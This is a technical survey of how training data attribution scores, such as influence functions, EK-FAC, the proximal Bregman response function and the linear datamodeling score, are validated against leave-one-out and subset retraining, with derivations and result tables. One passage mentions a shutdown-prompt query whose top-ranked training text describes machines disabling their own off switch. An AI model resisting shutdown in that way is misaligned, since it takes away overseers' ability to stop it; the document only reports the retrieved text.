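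How much small differences between training runs grow also depends on which layers are trained. If only the last layer is trained and its loss is convex, gradient steps on the shared examples never push two runs further apart, provided the learning rate is small enough. The gap grows only through steps that use the left-out example, and weight decay shrinks it. Retraining only the last layer therefore gives a clean, repeatable LOO effect, while retraining the full network may not. A last-layer score could correlate well with last-layer retraining, and an all-layer score badly with full retraining, simply because the effect of last-layer retraining is easier to measure.

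### How many runs one removal takes

The random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its batches, so training twice on the same data with different seeds gives different losses on the query. The leave-one-out effect of one example is often far smaller than this variation, so the difference in loss between a single run with the example and a single run without it mostly reflects the seeds.

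Suppose that removing a document raises the query's loss by 0.0005, and that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. With $m$ independent runs in each arm (with and without the document), the standard error of the difference between the averages is

$$0.01\sqrt{2/m}$$

Reducing the standard error to 0.00025, half the effect, requires $m = 3{,}200$, which means 6,400 training runs for one document. Even then, the estimate would be only two standard errors from zero.

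Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce the number of pairs needed, from 3,200 to 320 if the losses of matched runs have a correlation of 0.9. But the drift that Schioppa and colleagues measured tends to weaken this correlation the longer training lasts. A single matched pair gives the same number every time, but that number is the effect for one seed and may differ for another.

Noise also limits how strongly any score can correlate with the measured LOO effects. Suppose the true effects of different documents have a standard deviation of 0.0005 and the experimenter retrains once without each document. Even a perfect score would have a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. With 400 runs per document the limit would be 0.71, and with 3,200 it would be 0.94. The runs on the full data don't affect this limit, because an error in their average shifts every document's effect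 by the same amount. A low LOO correlation therefore can't be interpreted without an estimate of how repeatable the LOO effects are.

Basu and colleagues ran into this problem on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 and two test images, the correlations between influence scores and LOO effects were below 0.15. They then trained the original model for two more epochs, the length of each LOO run, without removing any image. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. The effect of leaving out one image in 1.2 million would probably be hard to detect against changes like these. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these fragility experiments, and the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence functions, in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

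Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measure the noise most directly in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They treat the LOO effect as a random variable because training on the same dataset can produce many different models. They used 150 MNIST images of three digits and 500 CIFAR-10 images, removed every training image in turn, and took the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero. A large p-value means the noise could explain the effect.

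For a two-layer CNN with different initial weights in each run, the average p-value of the LOO effects was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. With the initial weights fixed and only the batch order varying, the average was 0.025 on MNIST and 0.487 on CIFAR-10, so initialisation added more noise than batch order. One image in 150 is a far larger share of the data than one document in a language model's training set, which should have made its effect easier to detect. The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as absolute measures, because 0.692 is well above the average of about 0.5 that a well-calibrated test gives on pure noise.

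Training fewer weights did not make leave-one-out (LOO) effects clearer. Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer using only LoRA adapters, with about 600,000 trainable weights, roughly as many as in their three-layer CNN. When only the batch order varied, the average p-value on MNIST was 0.786 for the transformer and 0.370 for the CNN. They attribute the difference to the larger model's complexity, though smaller effects per image could also explain it. Full and partial retraining are the same in such a model, but LOO retraining still provides little evidence for checking an adapter-only score.

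Nguyen and colleagues also averaged influence functions and two simpler gradient scores over the runs and compared them with the averaged leave-one-out (LOO) effects. None of the scores correlated with the LOO effects on the two-layer CNN with MNIST, but ten runs may have been too few to measure those effects, so the scores weren't necessarily wrong. One score, the cosine between the training and query gradients, was far more stable across runs than the LOO effects, with an average p-value of 0.003. The researchers interpret this as overconfidence. For the same reason, a layer-restricted score that barely changes between seeds isn't necessarily accurate.

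They advise testing attribution methods on pairs whose LOO effect is large compared with the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments. Finding them takes many training runs, but looking for stable influence scores may be a shortcut, because pairs with a stable LOO effect tended to have those too.

Some recent work defines attribution in a way that accounts for the randomness of training. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, describe a 2025 proposal by Mlodozeniec and colleagues to predict how removing data changes the whole distribution of trained models. Kreer and colleagues' own method takes noisy training steps around the trained weights and records the losses on the training example and the query at each step. The score is the negative covariance of the two losses, which doesn't require inverting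 a curvature matrix. The calculation can cover all the weights or only a chosen subset, so it could be used to compare restricted and all-layer scores. But Kreer and colleagues tested it by retraining on random subsets of the training data, because they consider thousands of LOO runs computationally prohibitive.

### Comparing restricted and all-layer scores

Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues use LOO experiments to compare models, training set-ups and attribution methods. None of their main results tests both an all-layer score and a restricted score for the same network against the same LOO effects. The experiments show that all-layer scores often fail to match LOO effects in neural networks, but not whether leaving out layers would make the scores better or worse.

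Comparing an all-layer score with a restricted one directly would take a great many retraining runs. Suppose the all-layer score correlates at 0.6 with the true effects and the restricted score at 0.4, which is a large difference in practice. With one retraining run per removed document and the noise from the example above, the measured correlations would be about 0.03 and 0.02. If the two scores correlate at 0.5 with each other, separating them by two standard errors would take about 40,000 removed documents. An experimenter with a few hundred removals would probably find both scores equally poor, and could wrongly conclude that the dropped layers don't matter.

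The comparison is more practical for examples that have large effects on their own, such as a mislabelled image in a small dataset or the only document that mentions a rare name. The experimenter should choose these examples by their LOO effects, measured in separate runs from those that test the scores. Choosing them by the all-layer score would leave out examples that only the restricted score ranks highly, and so would miss some of the restricted score's mistakes. Even then, the results would apply mainly to unusual examples, and much less to text with many near copies, where removing a single example hardly changes the model.

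A last-layer score can first be checked with LOO retraining of the last layer alone, which takes little compute. If the last layer's loss is convex and the optimiser runs to the minimum, the seed hardly matters and one run per example is enough. This check can reveal a faulty score, but a score that passes still needs to be tested against full retraining.

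## The proximal Bregman response function as a substitute target

Bae and colleagues propose the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as a substitute for leave-one-out (LOO) retraining. To find it, an experimenter reweights one example and continues optimising from the trained weights, with penalties on changes to the model's outputs on the training data and on movement of the weights. Influence functions predict this response well even in networks where they fail to predict the results of retraining. How useful this agreement is depends on how closely the PBRF resembles retraining.

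### The objective

Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights at the end of training, whether or not training has converged, and let $h(\theta, x)$ be the network's outputs on input $x$. If example $z$ gets extra weight $\epsilon$, the PBRF is

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} D_k\big(h(\theta,x_k),\, h(\hat\theta,x_k)\big) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$$

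The middle term is the reweighted example. The last term penalises the squared distance between the new and old weights.

The first term takes the place of the ordinary training loss. Write $\ell_k(y)$ for the loss on example $k$ when the network's outputs are $y$. The Bregman divergence between new outputs $y$ and old outputs $\hat y$ is

$$D_k(y,\hat y) = \ell_k(y) - \ell_k(\hat y) - \nabla \ell_k(\hat y)^\top (y-\hat y)$$

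The Bregman divergence measures how far the loss at the new outputs lies above its tangent at the old ones. For a loss that is convex in the outputs, such as squared error or cross-entropy, it is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs haven't changed. With cross-entropy, it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old predicted probabilities to the new ones, which doesn't depend on the true label. Bae and colleagues compare minimizing it to training on a copy of the dataset with the model's own predictions as labels.

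Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Raising this to 0.95 lowers the ordinary loss from 0.105 to 0.051, so ordinary training would keep raising the probability. The Bregman term is zero at 0.9 and rises to 0.021 at 0.95, so it pulls the model back to its old prediction.

### From the objective to the influence formula

At the minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero:

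$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} J_k(\theta)^\top \Big[\nabla \ell_k\big(h(\theta,x_k)\big) - \nabla \ell_k\big(h(\hat\theta,x_k)\big)\Big] + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta) + \lambda(\theta-\hat\theta) = 0$$

Here $J_k(\theta)$ holds the derivatives of the outputs on example $k$ with respect to the weights. When $\epsilon = 0$, the old weights $\hat\theta$ solve this equation even if training stopped early, because the bracket and the last term both vanish.

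Now let $\epsilon$ be slightly different from zero and call the resulting shift in the weights $\Delta$. The outputs on example $k$ change by about $J_k\Delta$, so the bracket becomes about $M_k J_k \Delta$, where $M_k$ is the curvature of the loss in the outputs. With $r$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the old weights, the equation becomes

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k J_k^\top M_k J_k\Big)\Delta + \epsilon\, r + \lambda\Delta \approx 0$$

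The sum in parentheses is the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$. Solving for the shift gives

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1} r$$

Multiplying by the query gradient $q$ and setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives the predicted change in the query's loss from removing $z$, $\frac{1}{n}\,q^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1} r$. This is the damped influence formula that people use on neural networks.

Two choices that look like numerical conveniences have a different meaning in this derivation. One is the use of $G$ instead of the true Hessian. In ordinary training, the two matrices differ by a term that multiplies the curvature of the network's outputs, as functions of the weights, by the slope of the loss in the outputs. In the PBRF, the bracket takes the place of that slope. The bracket is zero at the old weights, so $G$ is exact there.

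The damping $\lambda$ is now part of the target, so each value defines a different PBRF. A larger value lets the parameters move less. If $\lambda$ is very large, $G$ hardly matters and the response is almost proportional to the training gradient. A plain product of gradients would then match the PBRF nearly perfectly, but that PBRF would have little to do with retraining.

### Five sources of mismatch

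Bae and colleagues get from LOO retraining to an influence score in five steps, changing one thing at a time:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between cold-start and warm-start retraining.
- The proximity gap comes from adding the weight-distance penalty to warm-start retraining.
- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the Bregman term. If training stopped early, continuing without $z$ mostly just finishes the training.
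- The linearisation error is the difference between the PBRF and its straight-line approximation in $\epsilon$.
- The solver error comes from computing the product with the inverse curvature matrix only approximately. They used LiSSA, an iterative method that sums a long series of curvature products.

They say "gap" for the first three because these change the question, while the last two are mistakes in computing the answer to it.

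A model with one weight shows how large the non-convergence gap can be. Suppose the training loss has curvature 2 and a slope of −0.1 at the current weight, and we remove one of 1,000 examples, whose gradient is 1. Ignoring damping, warm-start retraining moves the weight by 0.0505. The removal accounts for 0.0005 of this, and the other 0.05 comes from finishing the training, which the PBRF leaves out.

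To measure the five components, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. They continued training from $\hat\theta$ for half the original number of epochs under each modified objective, then measured the distance between the outputs of successive models, averaged over the training data. The damping was 0.01 for the transformer and 0.001 for the other models.

| Network | Data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
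|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Cancer, Diabetes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP | Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP | Energy | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP | MNIST (10%) | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP | FashionMNIST (10%) | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder | MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
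| LeNet | MNIST (10%) | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet | MNIST (10%) | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13 | MNIST (10%) | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20 | MNIST (10%) | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer | Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The rows are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In every neural network, the three gaps together are far larger than the two errors. The errors make up the largest share of the row's total in the transformer, the only language model, at about 5%. For the four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the proximity gaps are between 4.4 and 6.5 and the non-convergence gaps between 2.9 and 6.0, while no error exceeds 0.073.

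These distances don't measure how much each gap harms attribution, though. In the one-weight example, finishing the training adds the same shift of 0.05 whichever training example is removed, so it would dominate the distance but leave the ranking of the training examples unchanged.

Bae and colleagues also varied the set-up for an MLP on MNIST. More weight decay shrank all five components, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to the results of Basu and colleagues. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. An experimenter can therefore improve a score's agreement with the PBRF by raising the damping, but this also moves the PBRF further from retraining.

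### How well influence functions match the PBRF

The same five MNIST networks whose influence scores had little or no correlation with cold-start retraining gave much better results against the PBRF:

| Network | Pearson correlation with PBRF | Spearman correlation with PBRF |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

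LeNet's high Pearson and moderate Spearman correlations suggest that much of the agreement comes from a few removals with large effects. In separate tests on MLPs, two of them on regression tasks, Bae and colleagues found Pearson correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with the PBRF and −0.11 to 0.16 with cold-start retraining. When they used the true Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the Pearson correlations with the PBRF were 0.85 to 0.98.

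These results also rest on 20 removals each, but the contrast with retraining is too large and too consistent to be due to chance. It is also expected from the derivation, because the influence formula is the slope of the PBRF at $\epsilon = 0$ and removing one of several thousand examples is a very small change. The formula and the PBRF should therefore agree unless the solver is poor or the response is strongly curved.

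### The check on a language model

Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to validate their EK-FAC scores. They considered LOO retraining too compute-intensive and, following Bae and colleagues, a poor match for what influence functions approximate.

They began with networks small enough to optimise the PBRF to convergence: MLPs with two hidden layers on MNIST, FashionMNIST and two regression datasets, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each network, they scored 500 random training examples and correlated the scores with the PBRF, averaging over ten runs with different test examples. They then did the same for a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries, including the shutdown prompt and a sentence about inflation. For this model they approximated the PBRF with many steps of Adam, a standard optimiser. They warn that the objective is highly stochastic and that they can't be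 confident of solving it accurately for large models.

Grosse and colleagues compared three scores with the PBRF. The first used EK-FAC, with the damping for each weight matrix set to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue of its estimated curvature. The second used LiSSA, and the third was the product of the training and query gradients, without any curvature. On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated better with the PBRF than the gradient product did, and EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA with far less computation. They plot the correlations but don't state the values in the text. The result supports including curvature and shows that EK-FAC is an adequate substitute for a slower solver.

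The language-model test is harder to interpret as a check on leaving out layers. The scores cover only the MLP weights. The paper's formula for the PBRF minimises over all the weights, but its main account of the experiment doesn't specify which weights Adam could change. If Adam could change only the MLP weights, the scores and their target had the same restriction, so the correlation can't show what the attention layers would have added. If Adam could change all the weights, the test was more demanding, and a good correlation would be some evidence that MLP-only scores can stand in for whole-model scores. Even then, we would need a comparison with an all-layer score to find out how much the restriction worsened the scores.

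Most of the paper's examples come from a 52-billion-parameter model, for which Grosse and colleagues didn't compare influence scores with the PBRF. On the 810-million-parameter model, they found that splitting each layer's curvature into blocks, as they did for the largest model, only slightly lowered the correlation with ordinary EK-FAC scores.

### Influence at different depths

Since EK-FAC scores are sums of terms from individual layers, Grosse and colleagues could examine how influence was distributed across layers. In the 52-billion-parameter model, it was spread about evenly on average but varied by query. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple factual completions, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. For role-playing queries, it was mostly in the middle layers, with some at both ends. The smaller model showed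 roughly the same pattern, but less consistently.

They then restricted the scores to the lower, middle or upper third of the layers and read the top-ranked text. For a query about measuring inflation with the Consumer Price Index, the top passages from the lower and upper thirds both named the index. The top passage from the middle third discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal spending without naming it. For a query about a superintelligent AI, the top passage from the upper third was about companies that "survive and thrive", while the one from the middle third was about machines that would disable their own off switch. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the middle layers tend to give the most abstract matches, and that scores from the last layer alone probably miss important influences.

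They didn't test any of this by retraining, so the findings only describe how the scores behave. The comparison of thirds also covered only the 10,000 sequences that scored highest for the query in the original scan over all MLP layers, so it could have missed sequences that scored highly in only one of the thirds. The damping rule may also contribute to the even spread. Doubling all the gradients in a layer would quadruple both its curvature and its damping, leaving its contribution to the score unchanged. An even spread of influence is therefore compatible with very uneven gradients, and the distribution could look different under one fixed damping value for the whole model.

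An abstract match also isn't evidence of a larger effect. Removing the passage about off switches might change the model's answer less than removing the one about companies.

### The dispute over the target

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of LOO retraining, and so are not inherently fragile. The PBRF is also a practical target because it is well defined even when a network has many minima or has not finished training, conditions under which the classical derivation fails. Developers can use it as a fixed reference when comparing solvers. If a score differs from the PBRF, the error comes from the solver or the linear approximation, whereas a better solver may not bring a score closer to LOO retraining.

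They add that many uses of influence functions don't need exact LOO effects. In one test, they gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST images and ranked the images by how much removing each one would change the model's loss on that image under the PBRF. Inspecting the top 20% found over 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions did similarly well. This is good evidence for using the scores to clean data, but the experiment didn't test whether they predict the effect of a removal on some other query.

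Agreement with the PBRF doesn't establish agreement with retraining. Grosse and colleagues say they don't address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they want to understand, and they expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear ones, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global reorganisation of the model's representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* correctly presents the PBRF as a formulation that avoids unrealistic assumptions, but the PBRF avoids them by changing the target. Someone who wants to know what a model would have been like without a document still needs the original target, which is retraining without that document.

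The correlations that Bae and colleagues report limit how well the PBRF itself could have predicted retraining. For AlexNet, the influence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the PBRF, −0.16 with cold-start retraining and 0.51 with warm-start retraining. If all three figures come from the same removals, the 0.99 correlation means that the PBRF's own correlation must have been between about −0.3 and 0 with cold-start retraining, and between about 0.35 and 0.65 with warm-start retraining. The sample is small, but it suggests that the PBRF was of little use for predicting the effect of training AlexNet from scratch without an example.

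Some of the mismatch may come from how Bae and colleagues set up the comparison. They trained the original networks for $K$ epochs but the cold-start networks for $1.5K$, so the difference between the two included extra training as well as the removal. They reasonably regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance, but an experimenter can also deal with it by training both models for the same length of time, which requires neither the Bregman term nor the weight penalty.

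Bae and colleagues tried something close to this in an appendix. Starting from the trained weights, they trained once more on the full data and once more without the example, and added the difference between the resulting weights to the original ones. The Pearson correlations with influence scores (here computed with the true Hessian) rose substantially:

| Data | Ordinary warm start | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
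|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

This is probably the paper's most encouraging result for anyone who cares about retraining, because the two-stage procedure trains on the real labels without a proximity penalty. The procedure still uses a warm start, and the test covers only small MLPs, but the result suggests that influence functions capture more of the effect of continued training than the ordinary warm-start figures imply.

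Grosse and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model has many more parameters than its data can determine, so its final weights depend heavily on which of the equally good solutions the optimiser tends to reach. Current influence functions don't model this tendency. So even for a LoRA model, where full and partial retraining coincide, an adapter-only score could match the PBRF and still fail to predict the result of retraining.

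### Later uses

*Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024) uses the PBRF objective for a purpose other than attribution: estimating how uncertain a model is about a new input. The method adds the input to the training data with each possible label in turn and measures how easily the model can fit it. A large network can fit almost any label, so the method uses the PBRF's two penalties to keep the model close to its original state. Ng et al. found that when a model is overconfident, the penalty on its outputs can be too restrictive for it to fit an unlikely label, so they divide the outputs by a temperature to soften the penalty. The same restriction could matter for attribution, since real retraining doesn't have to preserve the old model's confident predictions.

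*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the PBRF to groups of examples by replacing the single reweighted example with a sum over the group, and evaluates linear estimates of group influence against the full nonlinear response. This is a more demanding test than removing one example, because Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rises sharply as more of the data is removed. The reference is still the PBRF, however, which the paper explicitly chooses over the response to the reweighted training objective.

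Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, rely on the PBRF to interpret scores for individual layers. They study activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by shifting its internal activations while it runs. Like Grosse and colleagues, they compute EK-FAC scores from the MLP weights only. They then use the separate scores for each transformer block to decide how much each example text counts when steering at that block. They report better steering than existing methods of the same type on toxicity, truthfulness and the induction of chosen concepts. Better steering shows that the layer scores are useful for selecting examples, but it doesn't test counterfactual fidelity, because steering changes neither the weights nor the training data.

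### A PBRF for some of the layers

An experimenter can define a PBRF for any set of layers by letting only those layers' weights change. The derivation above still holds with the other weights held constant, and it gives the restricted influence score. Giving each layer its own weight penalty and letting the penalty on the omitted layers grow without limit produces the same result. Omitting a layer is therefore an extreme form of damping, and it widens the proximity gap for the same reason ordinary damping does.

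A restricted score should therefore match a PBRF with the same restriction about as well as an all-layer score matches the full PBRF. A last-layer score might do better, since the outputs of most networks are linear in the last layer's weights. But the match would give no information about the layers held fixed, such as the embeddings in the earlier rare-name example.

Checking a restricted score against a PBRF with every weight free is more informative. It would show how much error comes from dropping terms and ignoring the coupling between layers, without the large seed effects of training from scratch. If an all-layer score did clearly better on the same examples, the restriction would have lost information about the model's local response. The damping matters here too, because in the earlier network with two weights, enough damping would give the full PBRF the same wrong ranking as the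 layer-1 score, and that score would wrongly pass the check.

Bae and colleagues didn't compare restricted and all-layer scores with the same full PBRF, and neither did Grosse and colleagues in their validation. This comparison would be feasible on a moderately sized language model, since Grosse and colleagues optimised a PBRF for a model with 810 million parameters. It would show whether the dropped layers matter for small movements around the trained weights, but only retraining can show whether they matter for a model that never saw the document.

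## Subset retraining and the linear datamodeling score

The effect of removing one example is usually too small to distinguish from the noise between training runs, so subset retraining removes many examples at once. An experimenter trains a model on each of many random subsets of the data, then checks whether the attribution scores predict which of these models do better on the query.

The idea comes from datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. A datamodel takes a subset of the training data and predicts the output of a model trained on it. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, write the linear version as

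$$\hat v(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Each example $i$ in the subset $S$ makes a fixed contribution $\theta_i$, whichever other examples are present. Estimating these contributions by regression requires retraining many models. Any method that gives one score per example can supply them instead, and retrained models are then needed only to test those scores. Park and colleagues introduced this test with TRAK and called it the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

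### Calculating the score

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, set out the procedure in detail:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. Papers often use half the data and an $M$ of 50 to 100.
2. Train a model on each subset with the original settings. Repeat this with $R$ random seeds and average the query's output over them.
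3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Take the Spearman correlation between these sums and the averaged outputs across the $M$ subsets. This is the LDS for one query.
5. Average over many queries.

If $s_i$ is the score of example $i$ and $\bar f(S_j)$ is the average output after training on subset $S_j$, then

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{\bar f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j} s_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

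where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. The output here is one that helpful examples raise, such as a log-probability. If it is a loss, the sign flips.

Suppose there are four training examples and four subsets of two examples each. For examples 1 to 4, scores A are (4, 3, 1, 0) and scores B are (4, 0, 2, 1). Ranks are in parentheses.

| Subset | Output after retraining | Sum of scores A | Sum of scores B |
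|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.9 (1st) | 7 (1st) | 4 (2nd) |
| {1, 3} | 0.6 (3rd) | 5 (2nd) | 6 (1st) |
| {2, 4} | 0.7 (2nd) | 3 (3rd) | 1 (4th) |
| {3, 4} | 0.2 (4th) | 1 (4th) | 3 (3rd) |

With no ties, the Spearman correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (M(M^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between the two ranks of a subset. For scores A, the squared differences sum to 2 and the LDS is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. For scores B, they sum to 10 and the LDS is 0. Example 1 has the highest score in both sets, but example 2, which is in the two best subsets, has a score of 0 in B.

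Scores of (3, 4, 0, 1) would get a perfect LDS of 1, even though no fixed contributions can reproduce these outputs exactly. The subsets {1, 2} and {3, 4} together contain each example once, and so do {1, 3} and {2, 4}. If each example's contribution were fixed, the outputs for both pairs of subsets would have the same total, but the totals are 1.1 and 1.3. The LDS compares only the order, so mild departures from additivity don't affect it.

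### Noise, seeds and confidence intervals

Retraining on subsets can give a much larger signal than leaving out one document. In the earlier leave-one-out example, individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.0005, against 0.01 for the variation between seeds. If there are 10,000 documents and their effects add up, the total effect varies between random halves of the data with a standard deviation of 0.025, which is 2.5 times the seed noise. A perfect score could then get an LDS above 0.9 with a single training run per subset. If each subset left out only a random 1% of the documents, the standard deviation would be 0.005 and the highest possible LDS would be about 0.4.

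Bae and colleagues varied the share of data removed and found that every method's LDS dropped sharply when each subset left out a single example. They also tested influence functions on linear and logistic regressions trained to the exact optimum, where there is no seed noise, and the LDS rose as the removals got smaller. The effects of small removals are therefore easier to predict, but seed noise makes them harder to measure.

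Averaging over seeds reduces the noise. Bae and colleagues trained 5 models per subset for their language tasks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for small regression problems. They used as many seeds as their compute allowed, because more seeds raised the LDS of the methods they were testing. Some of the gap between a method's LDS and 1 is therefore measurement noise, and results from papers with different numbers of seeds aren't directly comparable.

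The choice of subsets adds sampling error. For a single query, the standard error of the correlation is roughly 0.1 with 100 subsets and 0.14 with 50. Averaging over queries reduces this error less than it would if each query had its own retrained models. Bae and colleagues therefore bootstrap the subsets, repeatedly resampling them with replacement and recomputing the average LDS to get 95% confidence intervals. If a restricted score and an all-layer score are compared on the same resampled subsets, much of the error would cancel out of the difference.

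### Results on fine-tuned language models

Bae and colleagues used the LDS to test SOURCE, a method that accounts for the course of training. Removing an example changes every update that used it, and later steps shrink or enlarge the resulting shift in the weights. Unrolled differentiation tracks these effects exactly but requires the weights from every step. SOURCE instead divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. With six checkpoints and EK-FAC curvature, it takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function.

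On a small MLP trained on FashionMNIST, using one trained model, SOURCE had an LDS of 0.46, EK-FAC influence functions 0.30, TracIn 0.20 and TRAK 0.08. Averaging scores over ten models raised SOURCE to 0.53 and influence functions to 0.45. Bae and colleagues also estimated each example's effect directly, by comparing models trained with and without it across 512 random half-size subsets, but these estimates had an LDS of only 0.11. A few hundred retrained models are enough to test a set of scores but far too few to estimate the effects of thousands of examples.

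The paper's language-model test used GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. It covered 100 half-size subsets with five seeds each, for 500 models in total. SOURCE again outperformed influence functions and TracIn, though the paper gives the values only in a plot. SOURCE's advantage was clearest when training stopped early or had two stages with different data, conditions that an ordinary influence function can't represent.

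These scores cover the MLP and attention matrices but not the embeddings or the normalisation layers. GPT-2's token embeddings hold about 39 million of its 124 million parameters, and the model also uses this matrix to compute its next-token predictions. So a "whole-model" score on GPT-2 can leave out almost a third of the model's parameters.

*GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to compress gradients on the same kind of model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it on 50 subsets half the size of the training set, and computed block-diagonal influence scores from the linear layers only. LoGRA had an LDS of 0.12 when it kept 256 numbers per layer and 0.23 when it kept 4,096. Their new method, FactGraSS, had an LDS of 0.24 with 4,096 numbers per layer and compressed the gradients more than three times as fast as LoGRA.

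They also tried a random mask, which keeps the gradients of a few randomly chosen weights in each layer and discards the rest. With 4,096 weights per layer, less than 0.2% of the weights in one of GPT-2's large MLP matrices, the mask also got 0.24. So an influence score that discards most of the gradients can do as well as one that uses a dense projection of the same size. But the mask did worse than LoGRA at 1,024 weights per layer (0.15 against 0.18), and much worse than projection on a transformer that generates piano music (0.15 against about 0.4). The mask kept some gradients from every linear layer, so the result isn't evidence that one can drop whole layers.

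*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AirRep, which uses a small text encoder instead of the language model's weights or gradients. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples, recorded the losses on held-out queries, and trained the encoder to predict which subset would help a given query more. On four instruction datasets that the encoder had not seen, with 100 random subsets each, AirRep had an average LDS of 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best version of LoGRA, 0.16 for LESS and 0.11 for TracIn.

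On the SafeRLHF dataset, TF-IDF (a comparison of weighted word counts) scored 0.25 and LoGRA scored 0.27. On the other three datasets, TF-IDF stayed below 0.08 and LoGRA scored between 0.12 and 0.20. SafeRLHF mixes safe and unsafe responses, and random subsets contain different proportions of each. Any score that separates the two kinds of response may therefore predict much of the difference between the retrained models.

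Kreer and colleagues report that their Bayesian influence function matches the best classical influence functions in retraining tests and often does better. Each sampling step requires a forward pass over all the training and query examples being compared. They recommend their method for a few queries or for scores on individual tokens, and EK-FAC for many queries on whole sequences. Another advantage they cite is that their method works on any layer, while EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional ones. They go too far in saying that this excludes attention layers, because attention weights are linear layers and the SOURCE experiments scored them with EK-FAC. EK-FAC's more serious gap is embeddings and normalisation layers.

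### MAGIC and prediction for a fixed seed

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report much higher figures in *MAGIC*. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the query's output with respect to the weight of each training example, through the whole of training. It starts from the query gradient at the final model weights and works backwards one training step at a time. At each step, it calculates the effect of each example in the batch on the final output, then how sensitive that output is to the model weights one step earlier. The derivative passes through every model weight that the optimiser updates, so it includes the coupling between layers that EK-FAC omits.

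When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B fine-tuned with LoRA on instruction data. Existing methods got about 0.25 on the ResNet and did no better than chance on Gemma. For GPT-2 on WikiText, MAGIC's LDS was also close to 1 for small removals, but it fell as the share of removed data grew to 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes to the full dataset.

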